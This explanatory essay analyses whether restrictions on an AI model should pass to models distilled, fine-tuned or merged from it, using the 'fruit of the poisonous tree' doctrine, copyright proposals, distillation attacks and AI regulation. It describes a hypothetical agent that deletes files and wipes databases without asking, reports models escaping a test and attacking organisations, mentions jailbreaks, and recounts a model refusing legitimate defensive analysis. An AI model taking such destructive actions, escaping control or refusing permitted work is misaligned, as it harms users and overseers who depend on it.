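# Should safety restrictions on a model carry over to models distilled or fine-tuned from it?

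## Background: derived models and the rule against tainted evidence

A derived model is an AI model that a developer makes from an earlier one, either by reusing the earlier model's weights (the learned numbers that determine what a model does) or by training on its outputs. Derivation is common because adapting an existing model costs much less than training a large one from scratch. If the earlier model turns out to be unsafe or illicitly trained, for instance on data its developer had no right to use, a regulator, a court or the developer may restrict it. By then, developers may have derived other models from it, and someone has to decide whether the restriction covers those models too. Here, "ancestor" means the restricted model, and "descendant" means any model that developers make with its weights or outputs, whether directly or through intermediate models.

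American criminal law has dealt with a similar question for more than a century. If the police seize a company's papers illegally, the exclusionary rule generally bars prosecutors from using other evidence the papers led them to, with some exceptions. Lawyers call the barred evidence "fruit of the poisonous tree". The metaphor is easy to apply to models, but whether the rule also applies depends on what passes from one model to the next and on what the rule is for.

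### Routes from one model to another

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, its weights determine a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one.

Fine-tuning is the simplest way to derive one model from another. The developer copies the weights of a trained model, called the base model, and continues training on new data, such as medical conversations or records of an agent completing tasks. Full fine-tuning adjusts all the weights. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which needs less computing power, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra numbers to add to them. The derived model therefore contains the base model's weights, either slightly altered or unchanged with the extra numbers added.

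Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. It never copies the teacher's weights into the student. In the experiments in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026), for example, the teacher's weights stayed fixed while training changed the student's. The information that passes to the student depends on which of the teacher's outputs the developer can see.

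Often the student model learns only from the teacher model's text. The teacher answers a large set of prompts, and the student trains to predict those answers token by token. This is commonly called black-box distillation (*Student-in-the-Loop Chain-of-Thought Distillation via Generation-Time Selection*, 2026), whereas white-box distillation uses the teacher's probabilities. Black-box distillation requires only the ability to send prompts and read replies, so a rival company can do it through a paid interface without the consent of the teacher's developer. The student may copy the teacher only superficially. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) cites earlier work in which students closely imitated a teacher's style but lacked its underlying competence.

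A developer who can read the teacher's probabilities has more to copy. Suppose a teacher working on a full disk gives a 70% probability to asking the user what to do and 30% to deleting files. A single sampled reply records one choice or the other, and it would take many samples to convey the proportions. The probabilities convey them at once. In the standard training objective that Song and Zheng set out, the loss after a stretch of text $c$ is

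$$\ell(c) = -\sum_{a} q(a \mid c)\,\log \pi(a \mid c) = H(q) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \parallel \pi),$$

where $q$ is the teacher's probability for each possible next token $a$ and $\pi$ is the student's. The term $H(q)$, the teacher's entropy, measures how spread out the teacher's choices are, and nothing the student does can change it. Training therefore works on the other term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the student's probabilities lie from the teacher's. If the full-disk decision came down to a single token, a student that started at 50–50 would have a divergence of about 0.08. The divergence would reach zero only at 70–30, when the student leaned towards deletion exactly as much as the teacher. The sum runs over a vocabulary that both models share, so this form is easiest between models of one family.

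Both methods usually train the student on text the teacher wrote. In use, though, the student continues from its own text, including its mistakes, and may soon reach a situation the teacher's examples never covered. Song and Zheng trace this concern to older research on imitation learning, where a small error rate $\epsilon$ on the expert's examples can, in the worst case, lead to total error that grows as $\epsilon T^2$ over $T$ steps. On-policy distillation addresses this by having the student write an attempt and the teacher grade each token. *On-Policy Distillation*, by the AI company Thinking Machines, compares ordinary distillation to watching a grandmaster play, and on-policy distillation to having a teacher grade each of your own moves from "blunder" to "brilliant".

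*On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* compares two kinds of training that use the same teacher, student and comparison of probabilities, and differ only in which model writes the training text. An on-policy student trains on its own text, so it can learn from an ancestor that wrote none of its training data. An investigator who searched that data for the ancestor's writing would find nothing, even though the ancestor's grades had guided the training throughout.

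Synthetic-data pipelines link models more loosely. A model writes exercises, documents or worked solutions, a filter discards the bad ones, and the rest go into a new model's training set, often mixed with human text and other models' outputs. The developer need not want the new model to resemble the one that wrote the data. Only outputs pass between the models, but people publish and reuse such data sets, so a developer may unknowingly train on third-hand outputs from an ancestor model.

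Merging involves no training at all. The developer combines the weights of two or more models by arithmetic, in the simplest case as a weighted average,

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \lambda\,\theta_1 + (1-\lambda)\,\theta_2,$$

where $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the two models' lists of weights and $\lambda$ is the share that goes to $\theta_1$. Averaging requires models with the same internal layout, and it tends to work best when both are fine-tuned versions of one base model.

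Compressed copies let a large model run on a laptop or phone. Quantization stores each weight with less precision, and pruning deletes weights that contribute little. The result is nearly the same model. Some developers also call a small distilled student a compressed version of its teacher, which is confusing because the student need not contain any of the teacher's weights.

Fine-tuning, merging, quantization and pruning reuse weights, while distillation and synthetic data pass on only outputs. Real models often combine these routes. Song and Zheng describe self-distillation, in which a version of the student acts as its own teacher after the developer shows it extra information such as a worked solution, and students that learn from several specialist teachers. In an in-between case, a student and its teacher may both start from the same base model. They then share their starting weights,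 but the student has none of the weight changes from the teacher's later training.

### What a restriction can be

A restriction is any legal, contractual or company limit on releasing, using, exporting or building on a model. In a 2021 settlement, the US Federal Trade Commission required the photo-storage company Everalbum to delete facial-recognition models it had developed with its users' photographs. OpenAI's terms of use forbid customers to use its systems' outputs to develop competing models. In 2019, OpenAI held back the largest version of its text generator GPT-2 for about nine months because it feared misuse. Of these three restrictions, only OpenAI's contract term directly targets derived models.

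### The exclusionary rule

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits unreasonable searches and seizures, but its text contains no rule about evidence that officers obtain by violating it. Judges created the exclusionary rule, which bars the prosecution from using that evidence at a criminal trial. The rule would be easy to evade if it covered only the evidence officers seized directly, and the U.S. Supreme Court extended it to derived evidence early, in *Silverthorne Lumber Co., Inc. v. United States* (1920). Federal officers arrested Frederick Silverthorne and his father at their homes and, while holding them, went to the family company's office and took every book and paper in it without authority. A court ordered the government to return the originals. By then officials had photographed and copied the important ones, and prosecutors had framed a new indictment from what they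 learned. They then subpoenaed the originals. The company refused to produce them, and the trial court fined it $250 for contempt and ordered Silverthorne to jail until he complied.

The Supreme Court reversed. Justice Holmes wrote that evidence acquired in a forbidden way "shall not be used at all", since otherwise the government would only need to take two steps instead of one. But he added that the government may still prove the same facts if it learns of them from an independent source. An AI developer could do something similar to what the government tried in Silverthorne, by withdrawing an unsafe model but keeping the models distilled from it in service.

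The phrase "fruit of the poisonous tree" came nineteen years later, in *Nardone v. United States* (1939), a fraud prosecution in which federal agents had tapped telephones in breach of a statute. The lower court had read the statute as barring only the intercepted conversations, so prosecutors could still follow up what they had overheard. Justice Frankfurter, writing for the U.S. Supreme Court, rejected that reading. He held that the accused must first show that the wiretapping was unlawful, and must then have a chance to show that a substantial part of the case came from it. The government may answer that its evidence had an independent origin. Frankfurter also accepted that the connection between the wrong and the evidence may become "so attenuated as to dissipate the taint". Taint here means the legal disadvantage that passes from a wrongful source to what comes from it.

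The U.S. Supreme Court considered how far the taint passes in *Wong Sun v. United States* (1963). Acting on a vague tip, narcotics agents in San Francisco broke into James Wah Toy's laundry and arrested him in his bedroom. Toy told them about a man named Johnny, who handed over just under an ounce of heroin when they found him. This led the agents to Wong Sun, whom they also arrested without good grounds. He was released pending trial, came back voluntarily several days later and confessed.

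The Court excluded Toy's bedroom statement and barred the use of the heroin against him. The prosecutor had admitted that agents would not have found the drugs without Toy's help. Justice Brennan's test was whether officers had obtained the evidence "by exploitation of" the illegal act or by means sufficiently distinct from it. He declined to treat evidence as tainted merely because it would not have come to light "but for" that act. Wong Sun's confession was admissible under this test because his release and voluntary return had broken its connection with his arrest. The heroin, though excluded against Toy, could also be used against Wong Sun because seizing it from someone else had not violated his rights.

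The rule's purpose helps explain that result. In *Stone v. Powell* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court named deterrence as the primary justification: officers have less reason to search illegally if prosecutors cannot use what they find. The rule does not compensate the victim, whose privacy is already lost. The Court gave only limited weight to a rival justification, that judges become complicit in the illegality by accepting such evidence. It pointed out that grand juries may hear illegally seized evidence and that prosecutors may sometimes use it to contradict a defendant's testimony. It also conceded that it had assumed the deterrent effect without empirical evidence. The rival justification has survived in dissents. When the majority in *Utah v. Strieff* (2016) confined the rule to cases where deterrence outweighs the social cost, Justice Sotomayor replied that exclusion also keeps courts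 from becoming party to lawless conduct.

Four exceptions matter here.

- Independent source: courts admit evidence that the police also acquired by a separate and lawful route.
- Inevitable discovery: courts admit evidence that the police would have found anyway.
- Attenuation: courts admit evidence when its link to the illegal act is remote, or when some intervening event has interrupted the link.
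- Good faith: courts admit evidence that officers gathered in reasonable reliance on, for example, a warrant that later proved invalid.

The majority in *Strieff* described the first three exceptions as questions of causation. The good-faith exception depends on what the officers reasonably believed, and can allow evidence obtained through a plain violation. In the case that became *Chatrie v. United States*, the trial judge found that a warrant for phone-location data clearly violated the Fourth Amendment but admitted the data under this exception. The U.S. Supreme Court held in June 2026 that obtaining the data was a search, but it did not review the exception because it had agreed to decide only whether the police had violated the Amendment.

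Other countries have less strict rules. English courts generally admit illegally obtained evidence, but they can exclude it if it would make the trial unfair.

### Where the analogy breaks

The exclusionary rule presupposes that the evidence itself is sound. The U.S. Supreme Court said in *Stone* that the physical evidence excluded is "typically reliable", and it quoted Justice Black's remark that the way evidence is seized ordinarily does not make it untrustworthy. For example, the unlawfulness of a raid does not change whether a seized substance is heroin. Courts exclude such evidence to deter police from future unlawful searches, even though some guilty people go free as a result.

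A descendant of an unsafe model may itself be dangerous, so restricting it can protect people directly, even if the restriction deters nobody. This changes how much the exceptions to the evidence rule should matter for models. A company that fine-tuned the ancestor without knowing about its defect ends up with the same weights as one that knew and did the same training, so good faith affects blame but not the hazard. Conversely, a developer who copied the ancestor in open breach of contract may have a student model that inherited nothing harmful.

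In *Wong Sun*, taint depended on how the evidence was connected to each defendant, so the same heroin could be barred as evidence against Toy and allowed against Wong Sun. A model's tendency to delete files, by contrast, is a property of the model itself and remains wherever the model is used. Evaluators can also test for that tendency, whereas testing the heroin could not show whether the agents had a warrant. The legal rule fits better when the ancestor model's only fault was how its developer trained it, for example on stolen data. Its descendants may then be as safe as any other model, so the case for restricting them must rest largely on deterrence or on fairness to whoever was wronged.

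### Models A to E

A hypothetical family of models illustrates these differences. Model A is an agent that runs commands and edits files on a company's computers. Its developer fine-tuned it from a base model. Testers discover that when a task stalls, A sometimes deletes files or wipes a database without asking, and A is then restricted. By that time, four other models in the family already exist.

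| Model | How its developer made it | Starting weights | What it took from A |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | Fine-tuned a copy of A | A | Weights |
| C | Trained a student on A's filtered outputs | A's base model | Outputs |
| D | Trained a student on A's answers | A different base model | Outputs |
| E | Merged A with another model, giving A 30% | A and the other model | Weights, in part |

C's developer filtered out every record in which A did something destructive, so C never saw an example of the behaviour. Research on subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a teacher's trait (a behavioural tendency such as acting without permission) from data that show no sign of it, gives reason to doubt that the filtering kept A's traits out of C. D's developer did not filter the records, but D began from weights unrelated to A's.

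E is the hardest to judge by looking at its recipe. Suppose that the other model in the merge, M, is a well-behaved fine-tune of the same base model. Writing $\theta_0$ for the weights of that base model,

$$\theta_E = 0.3\,\theta_A + 0.7\,\theta_M = \theta_0 + 0.3\,(\theta_A - \theta_0) + 0.7\,(\theta_M - \theta_0).$$

E therefore keeps 30% of the change that fine-tuning made to A's weights. A model's behaviour does not change in proportion to its weights, so E might have lost the trait entirely or might wipe databases almost as often as A.

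## State why the ancestor was restricted

Whether model E should inherit A's restriction depends on how much of A remains after the merge and on why A was restricted. So far the reason has been that A deletes files and wipes databases. Suppose instead that A behaves perfectly, but a court finds that its developer trained it on pirated books. Tests showing that E never deletes anything would then be irrelevant. Or suppose that A's developer opened thousands of accounts under false names and trained A on answers from a rival's model. The rival's complaint is about the time and money that A's developer saved, which E's good behaviour does not address.

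| Why the ancestor is restricted | What extending the restriction to descendants achieves | Evidence that should end it |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe behaviour | Prevents harm | Tests showing that the descendant lacks the trait |
| Training on unlawfully obtained data | Deters unlawful collection of data | Records showing that the descendant does not depend on the ancestor, or proof that its developer has removed the data's influence |
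| Capabilities extracted from another company's model without permission | Removes an unfair gain | Records showing that extraction contributed little, or proof that the head start has expired or that the developer has paid for it |

In the extraction case, the ancestor is the model trained on the rival's answers, and the descendants are the models other people later built from it. The rival did nothing wrong, and its own model stays on the market.

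When the concern is unsafe behaviour, ancestry is only a reason to suspect a problem. A regulator restricts B because a fine-tuned copy of A probably deletes files too, and that reason no longer applies if good tests show that B does not. But it is hard to know when tests are good enough. A deletes files only when a task stalls, so evaluators would miss the problem if they gave B only tasks it could finish. They also need many stalled tasks. If A deletes files in 1% of stalled tasks and B does so at the same rate, B has a 37% chance of deleting nothing in 100 stalled tasks ($0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$). It takes about 300 to reduce that chance to 5%.

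Restricting a harmless model can still discourage the next developer from pirating books, if that developer expects to lose the benefit. When the purpose is instead to remove an unfair gain, the size of the gain matters, because a restriction that takes away more than the developer gained is a punishment.

An ancestor can also be restricted for several reasons. If A wiped databases and its developer trained it on pirated books, clean safety tests on C would lift its safety restriction but not its copyright restriction. If a regulator records only that A is restricted, C's developer won't know what to prove.

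### Training on unlawfully obtained data

The most detailed proposal for carrying restrictions over to a model's descendants comes from copyright. To win an infringement case in the United States, an author normally has to show that the defendant had access to her work and produced something substantially similar. *Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) argues that chains of models defeat this test. Suppose a model is trained on an author's novel. Its developer filters out any outputs that resemble the novel too closely and uses the rest to train a second model, which supplies training data for a third. Nothing the third model writes looks much like the novel, though some of its ability may still come from it. The paper proposes a rule based on a model's lineage instead of its resemblance to the original, an idea borrowed from the "fruit of the poisonous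 tree" doctrine.

The rule applies only after a court has found that the ancestor's training infringed copyright and that no defence excuses it. The main defence is fair use, which permits some unlicensed copying, especially for a new purpose. Mukherjee and Chang's example of a suitable judgment is a 2025 ruling against Ross Intelligence, which had used the legal publisher Westlaw's summaries of points of law to build a competing research tool. Requiring a judgment protects developers from speculative claims, but it also lets a developer avoid the rule by settling first. Authors who sued Anthropic over pirated books, a case the proposal also discusses, reached a proposed $1.5 billion settlement.

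The author must next show that the later model is "principally derived" from the infringing model, meaning that it depends materially on that model. A model qualifies if it starts from the ancestor's weights, is distilled from the ancestor or is merged from the ancestor and another model. It also qualifies if the ancestor's synthetic data makes up a material portion of its training set. If a court had found that A's training infringed copyright, B, C, D and E would all qualify. Mukherjee and Chang reason that all of a merged model's parameters inherit what the ancestor learned, but they give no experimental evidence for this and set no minimum share, so a merge with 3% of A might count as fully as E with its 30%. For mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many specialised sub-networks, they allow taint to attach to the affected sub-networks alone. A developer who fine-tunes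 a lawfully trained base model on licensed company documents would ordinarily fall outside the rule.

Once the author has shown both things, the court presumes that the later model is tainted, and its developer has to respond. Under the ordinary federal rule on presumptions, the developer would only need to produce some evidence, and the author would still have to persuade the court. Mukherjee and Chang want courts to make the developer prove its case on the balance of probabilities, so that it loses if the evidence is evenly matched, because only the developer holds the training records. They point to patent law, where a manufacturer accused of secretly using a patented process may have to prove that it used a different one. But they are asking judges to create their rule without a statute like the one Congress passed for patents.

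The developer has two ways to rebut the presumption:

- Clean lineage: it proves that the model has an independent and lawful training history. It would hand over a "Provenance Packet" with tamper-evident lists of every training data set, the licences, and a record of which saved model each later one started from.
- Purged taint: it proves that it has removed the ancestor's influence, either by retraining from scratch on clean data or by machine unlearning, a family of techniques for removing the effect of particular data from a trained model. Filtering the ancestor's outputs would not be enough.

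Independent auditors would have to confirm a purge using methods they had registered in advance. Attacks that try to detect whether a text was in the training set could support the auditors' findings but not settle the matter, because they have known error rates. If the documents didn't resolve the question, the court could appoint a neutral expert to examine the model under seal, so that neither side's lawyers would see its weights.

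If the developer fails, the court chooses from a graded set of remedies. It could order the developer to disable the tainted components, or bar the model for as long as lawful development would have taken. It could instead let the model stay in use and require a continuing royalty, damages and a share of past profits. Destruction is for exceptional cases, such as wilful and continued infringement or taint that nobody can remove.

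Mukherjee and Chang liken the two rebuttals to the independent-source and attenuation exceptions in criminal procedure. They provide no rebuttal based on inevitable discovery or good faith, although both have some influence on the remedy. The presumption still applies to a developer who could easily have trained an equally good model on licensed books, but if the court bars the model for the time lawful development would have taken, the bar will be short. The presumption also applies to a developer who did not know that the ancestor infringed, though a court may reduce the damages and issue a narrower order.

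### Lemley's objection

Nine years earlier, Lemley's *The Fruit of the Poisonous Tree in IP Law* (2017) had warned against applying such a rule widely. It discusses products that do not themselves infringe, but whose makers infringed someone's rights while developing them. American law treats these products inconsistently. The owner of a stolen trade secret can claim profits even from a product that does not contain the secret. In one case Lemley describes, a company saw a competitor's confidential patent applications during talks to buy the business, then used them to design a product that would avoid the patents. The court held the company liable, partly for that use. A copyright owner, by contrast, can neither block a non-infringing final product nor collect damages on it. Patent law falls in between. If a scientist discovers a drug with an unlicensed patented microscope, a court will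 not ban the drug, but the microscope's patent owner may be able to claim royalties on the drug.

Lemley proposes to decide all such cases on three factors. The first is how different and valuable the defendant's own contribution is, since a more valuable contribution is a stronger reason not to ban the product. The second is whether the defendant infringed wilfully, because only people who choose to infringe can be deterred. The third is how hard the original infringement is to detect or to remedy directly. He is wary of this last factor because an owner who recovers little may have contributed little, so he would count difficulty of detection but not a complaint that damages were too low. He thinks these factors justify following the taint by default in trade secret law, since thefts of secrets are usually deliberate and hidden. In other fields he would reserve the rule for wilful infringement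 that might otherwise go unremedied, and in every field he would limit it where the defendant has added a great deal.

His factors would distinguish between models that the lineage rule at first treats alike. Suppose again that A's only fault is its pirated training data. A company would have a weak case for keeping its student model on the market if it had secretly distilled A to get around the judgment and added little of its own. The case would be strong for a hospital that fine-tuned a descendant of A without knowing its origin and spent two years turning it into a good diagnostic tool.

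Mukherjee and Chang reply that the factors become unworkable in a chain of models. Decisions about training data are spread across teams and automated pipelines, so courts cannot easily find a single wrongdoer's intent at each stage. Detection becomes much harder with each generation. Nobody can say what one illicit input contributed to a general-purpose model several steps later.

The reply about intent is fair where a developer trains on third-hand data sets, but someone at C's company decided to distil A, and emails and invoices would probably show it. The reply about detection supports Lemley's test, because he treats difficulty of detection as a reason to extend the remedy. The reply about contribution is the strongest, but it also counts against their own proposal. A court that awards a share of profits has to divide them between the infringing and lawful parts of the model, which is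 the calculation they call speculative. Copyright law places the burden of that division on the infringer, and a court could do the same when applying Lemley's first factor.

The remaining disagreement is about priorities. Mukherjee and Chang accept that under their rule a valuable and original use at the end of the chain cannot cure an infringement at the start of it, because they think this is necessary to stop developers from laundering copyrighted work. Lemley would let the original owner recover the value it contributed but would not let the owner stop the later developer from selling the product.

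Their proposal concerns copyright and would need changes before it could be used in safety regulation. A regulator that has just learned that A wipes databases cannot wait for a final judgment. The presumption would also need a different justification. Mukherjee and Chang note that a presumption satisfies due process if the fact proved is rationally connected to the fact presumed. Their rule presumes taint, a legal status they define by descent, so the connection is nearly automatic. A safety rule would presume that C deletes files, and experiments would be needed to establish whether training on A's outputs makes that likely. The argument about who holds the records still applies, since C's developer knows how it trained C and outsiders may not.

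### Capabilities extracted from another company's model

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls distillation a legitimate method that leading labs routinely use to make cheaper versions of their own models. Anthropic objects to how three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, got access to its model Claude. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, in breach of its terms of service and regional restrictions. It says a competitor can acquire powerful capabilities this way in a fraction of the time and at a fraction of the cost of developing them.

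In NSTM-4, a memorandum of 23 April 2026, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office, accused foreign entities based mainly in China of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports his claim that they hid behind proxy accounts and used jailbreaks, prompts that defeat a model's safeguards, to expose proprietary information. He also conceded that the resulting models lack the originals' full capabilities, according to Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

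Kratsios promised to share information with American companies, help them coordinate their defences, develop best practices and "explore" ways to hold foreign actors accountable. None of these measures restricts a model. The think tank IAPS, in *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), called for specific accountability mechanisms, and a bill in Congress would authorise sanctions on the companies responsible. Government Executive (2026) reported that a presidential memorandum in June directed senior officials to work with AI companies to keep others from stealing or copying advanced models.

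In September 2026, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, made more detailed accusations in a joint advisory on Chinese distillation campaigns, adding Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three companies Anthropic had named. They said the six had extracted billions of tokens since late 2024, often through resellers known as "transfer stations" that hide where requests come from. According to the agencies, distillation is the core of these companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement", and has greatly shortened their development times. They called DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data. Their three main recommendations are for American companies to detect suspicious use, subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers, and share intelligence. But they do not recommend restricting the models the six companies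 have already trained, or anything others have built on those models.

Extending a restriction to those later models would be one way to remove the gain. Trade secret law already does this, as Lemley explains with two imaginary inventors. Anne needs two years to bring her secret to market, at which point it becomes public. Benjamin steals it after one year, so he could start selling a year earlier than if he had waited for it to become public. A court can bar him from the market for that year, which puts him where he would have been without the theft, or let him sell and make him pay Anne a royalty. For a distilled model, the equivalent bar would last as long as the development time saved. If independent development would have taken 18 months and the developer took 6, the bar would last a year. After that, the model and its descendants would have no advantage left to remove.

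The gain can spread well beyond the company that took it. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026) describes a "distillation cascade", in which extracted capabilities pass to other Chinese labs through published techniques and open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Sanctions on named companies cannot easily restrict these later users. But American firms have also built products on Chinese open-weight models under permissive licences. They benefit from any extraction too, although they took nothing, and a rule that restricted everyone who benefited would restrict them as well.

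Measuring the gain requires knowing how much the extraction contributed. In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, Sokhansanj (2026) urges policymakers to establish this before they adopt new restrictions. The contribution is disputed even in the most prominent case. US officials accused Moonshot of training its Kimi K3 model on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Moonshot denied distilling K3 from any other model, and the AI researcher Nathan Lambert said that, given the timing, Fable 5 probably had no effect as a teacher. US agencies repeated the accusation in September.

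The agencies' advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August 2025, and Anthropic didn't release Sonnet 4.5 until September. DeepSeek may have used them for later versions of its models, but a regulator trying to calculate a head start would need to know which model was distilled from which, and when.

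It is also unclear what law the distillers broke. In *Stealing the mind of a machine*, Karim (2026) asks whether distillation is theft or merely learning if nobody holds copyright in an AI's outputs. Distillation would still breach Anthropic's terms of service, but a contract normally binds only the people who agreed to it, and someone who downloads K3 never agreed to those terms.

*The AI Model Distillation Paradox* (Klaassen, 2026) argues that the US government has taken inconsistent positions on training. On 1 September 2026, the Justice Department told the court hearing the *New York Times* case against OpenAI that training on copyrighted text is fair use. About a week later, the security agencies called Chinese companies' training on the outputs of American models malicious.

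The agencies have a partial answer, since much of their complaint is about false accounts, disguised locations and broken terms of use, and a company could in principle distil a model without any of these. But the wrong then depends on how a developer obtained its training material, and some American developers obtained theirs from pirate libraries. A government that restricts descendants of a model trained through fraudulent accounts would need to explain why it does not restrict descendants of a model trained on pirated books. If the Justice Department's view of fair use prevails, Mukherjee and Chang's presumption will also rarely apply, because few courts will find that an ancestor's training was unlawful.

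Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence suggesting that new methods of preventing extraction have cut the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%. Lemley's third factor gives more weight to hereditary restrictions when the original wrong is hard to stop or detect. If the evidence is right, the case for such restrictions on future models is weaker under this factor, but the new methods don't affect models that developers have already trained.

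Part of the argument against extraction is about safety. Anthropic says that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the safeguards that stop the original from helping with, for example, bioweapons. Evaluators can test this claim by giving a distilled model dangerous requests. If the model refuses them, this argument for restricting it fails, but the complaint about unfair gain is unaffected.

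### Testing every model regardless of ancestry

If tests can settle whether a model is safe, a regulator might do better to test models regardless of their ancestry. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) takes this position. Every sufficiently capable model, American or Chinese, would have to pass tests for cybersecurity risk, biological weapons and loss of human control before release. Testing would continue after release, and the regulator could withdraw a model if a new flaw appeared. Companies would take complaints about stolen intellectual property to the International Trade Commission, a US agency that can bar infringing imports.

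Recent incidents give this position considerable support. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. Anthropic later reported that its models had also escaped onto the internet and attacked three organisations. Nobody had accused either company of distilling these models from a rival's, so a rule against illicitly distilled models would not have covered them. When Hugging Face investigated its break-in, an American model refused to analyse the attack data because it mistook the request for hacking. Hugging Face instead used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI, which was one of the six companies that the security agencies later accused. A ban based on ancestry might have removed this useful defensive tool without restricting the models that carried out the attacks.

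Testing Chinese models also looks feasible. The US standards agency NIST has already done a preliminary analysis of K3. Anthropic favours measures against distillation by Chinese companies, but it also supports safety tests for all sufficiently capable models. China already requires developers to submit public-facing models to its internet regulator, though mainly to control their content.

But evaluators find only the problems they test for. A programme that tests for cyberattacks, bioweapons and loss of control might well pass model B, even though B wipes a database when it gets stuck. Someone who knew that B came from A would know to test for that. A small student of A might also fall below the capability threshold and escape testing altogether. Ancestry is therefore useful even to a regulator who cares only about danger, because it shows which models need extra tests and what those tests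 should cover. It does not show that a model should stay restricted after passing them.

Testing every model also doesn't address the other two grounds for restriction. A model may pass every safety test even if it was trained on pirated books or built through 24,000 false accounts. Ancestry would still matter if those disputes went to the Trade Commission, because the commission would have to decide whether an imported model came from someone else's protected work. The commission can hear claims over patents, trademarks, copyright and trade secrets. If Karim's doubts about copyright are justified and the company cannot show a trade secret either, its remaining claim may be for breach of contract against the customer who opened the accounts.

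## Check which existing rules reach the descendant

Few existing rules mention descendants. Whether they restrict B, C, D or E usually depends on how much computing power went into training, which company made the model, how that company got its training material, whether an official order names the model, or what its licence says. Data-protection law and deletion orders like the one against Everalbum can also apply to a model built with unlawfully obtained data.

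### Rules based on computing power

The EU's AI Act places duties on the providers of general-purpose models, and a company that modifies someone else's model can become a provider itself. As an indicative test, the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat the company as a provider if the computing power it uses for the modification is "greater than a third of the training compute of the original model".

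Suppose that training A, including its base model, took $3 \times 10^{25}$ operations. B's developer would become a provider only if its fine-tuning took more than $10^{25}$. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for every token. If A has 100 billion weights and B's developer fine-tuned it on a billion tokens, the total is

$$6 \times 10^{11} \times 10^{9} = 6 \times 10^{20},$$

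which is less than one ten-thousandth of the threshold. B's developer may not know how much computing A took. If it cannot estimate the figure either, the guidelines substitute a third of $10^{25}$, the level above which the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. That lowers the threshold to about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$, still thousands of times more than B's developer used.

Even a modifier that crossed the threshold would not inherit a restriction on A, though it would have its own duties, such as documenting the modification and the new training data. Article 93 of the Act lets the Commission require A's provider to withdraw or recall the model, but the article does not mention copies that other companies have already modified.

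Computing power is also a poor guide to danger. A's developer may have taught A to wipe databases with a fine-tune no bigger than B's. E's developer did no training, so it would stay under the threshold no matter how much of A it mixed in. For distillation, the Act counts the operations that generate a student's synthetic data towards the student's total, but it doesn't mention the far larger number that trained the teacher. Cravath (2026) explains that distillation can produce powerful capabilities with a fraction of the operations.

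California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers "frontier" models, which are those trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. The count includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" by the developer. A frontier developer that releases a "substantially modified version" of such a model must publish a new transparency report. But the statute defines a frontier developer by the computing power the developer itself used, so a small company that fine-tunes someone else's frontier model probably isn't covered. SB 53 doesn't mention distillation.

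The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the computing for the student cost more than $5 million, a threshold low enough to include many commercial students. The governor signed the act on the understanding that amendments would bring it closer to California's law, with the same threshold of $10^{26}$ operations, and it takes effect in January 2027. At $3 \times 10^{25}$ operations, A is too small for either state's law, and a clause about students of frontier models would not apply to C or D because their teacher isn't a frontier model. In any case, both laws are mainly about publishing safety plans and reporting incidents, and neither would ban B because of a fault in A.

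### Rules based on who made the model

AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532* reproduces a section of US law that bans certain AI models from the Defense Department's systems and from its contractors' work. The ban covers "any artificial intelligence, or successor artificial intelligence, developed by the Chinese company DeepSeek", as well as AI developed by High Flyer, DeepSeek's parent company, or by any entity that High Flyer owns, funds, supports or holds at least 20% of. The definition sets out these corporate ties in some detail but has no wording on fine-tuning, merging or distillation.

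The term closest to covering a descendant is "successor", which the section does not define. Freshfields' *AI Supply Chain and Security* warns that it raises "potentially complex questions" about how broadly officials might read it. In ordinary use, a successor is the next version of a product, as V4 would be to V3. The phrase "developed by" also appears to apply to both halves of the definition, so a successor would have to come from DeepSeek too, which makes it hard to count an American company's fine-tune as one.

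The fine-tune might still count as DeepSeek's own AI, because it contains DeepSeek's weights. In February 2025, the American search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had trained further to answer questions censored in China. DeepSeek had already done most of the work that made the model capable. A defence contractor that used R1 1776 would be taking a considerable risk. Freshfields expects that companies will have to certify that they comply, and a false certificate could lead to liability under the False Claims Act, which penalises companies that defraud the government.

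A student model is much easier to defend under Section 1532. When DeepSeek released R1, it also published smaller models it had made by training Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen on R1's answers. The section covers those students because DeepSeek developed them, even though their starting weights came from elsewhere. If an American company trained the same Llama model on the same answers, it would get nearly the same student, but the ban would probably not apply because DeepSeek would not have developed it. If Congress was worried about behaviour that passes through training data, the section leaves a large gap.

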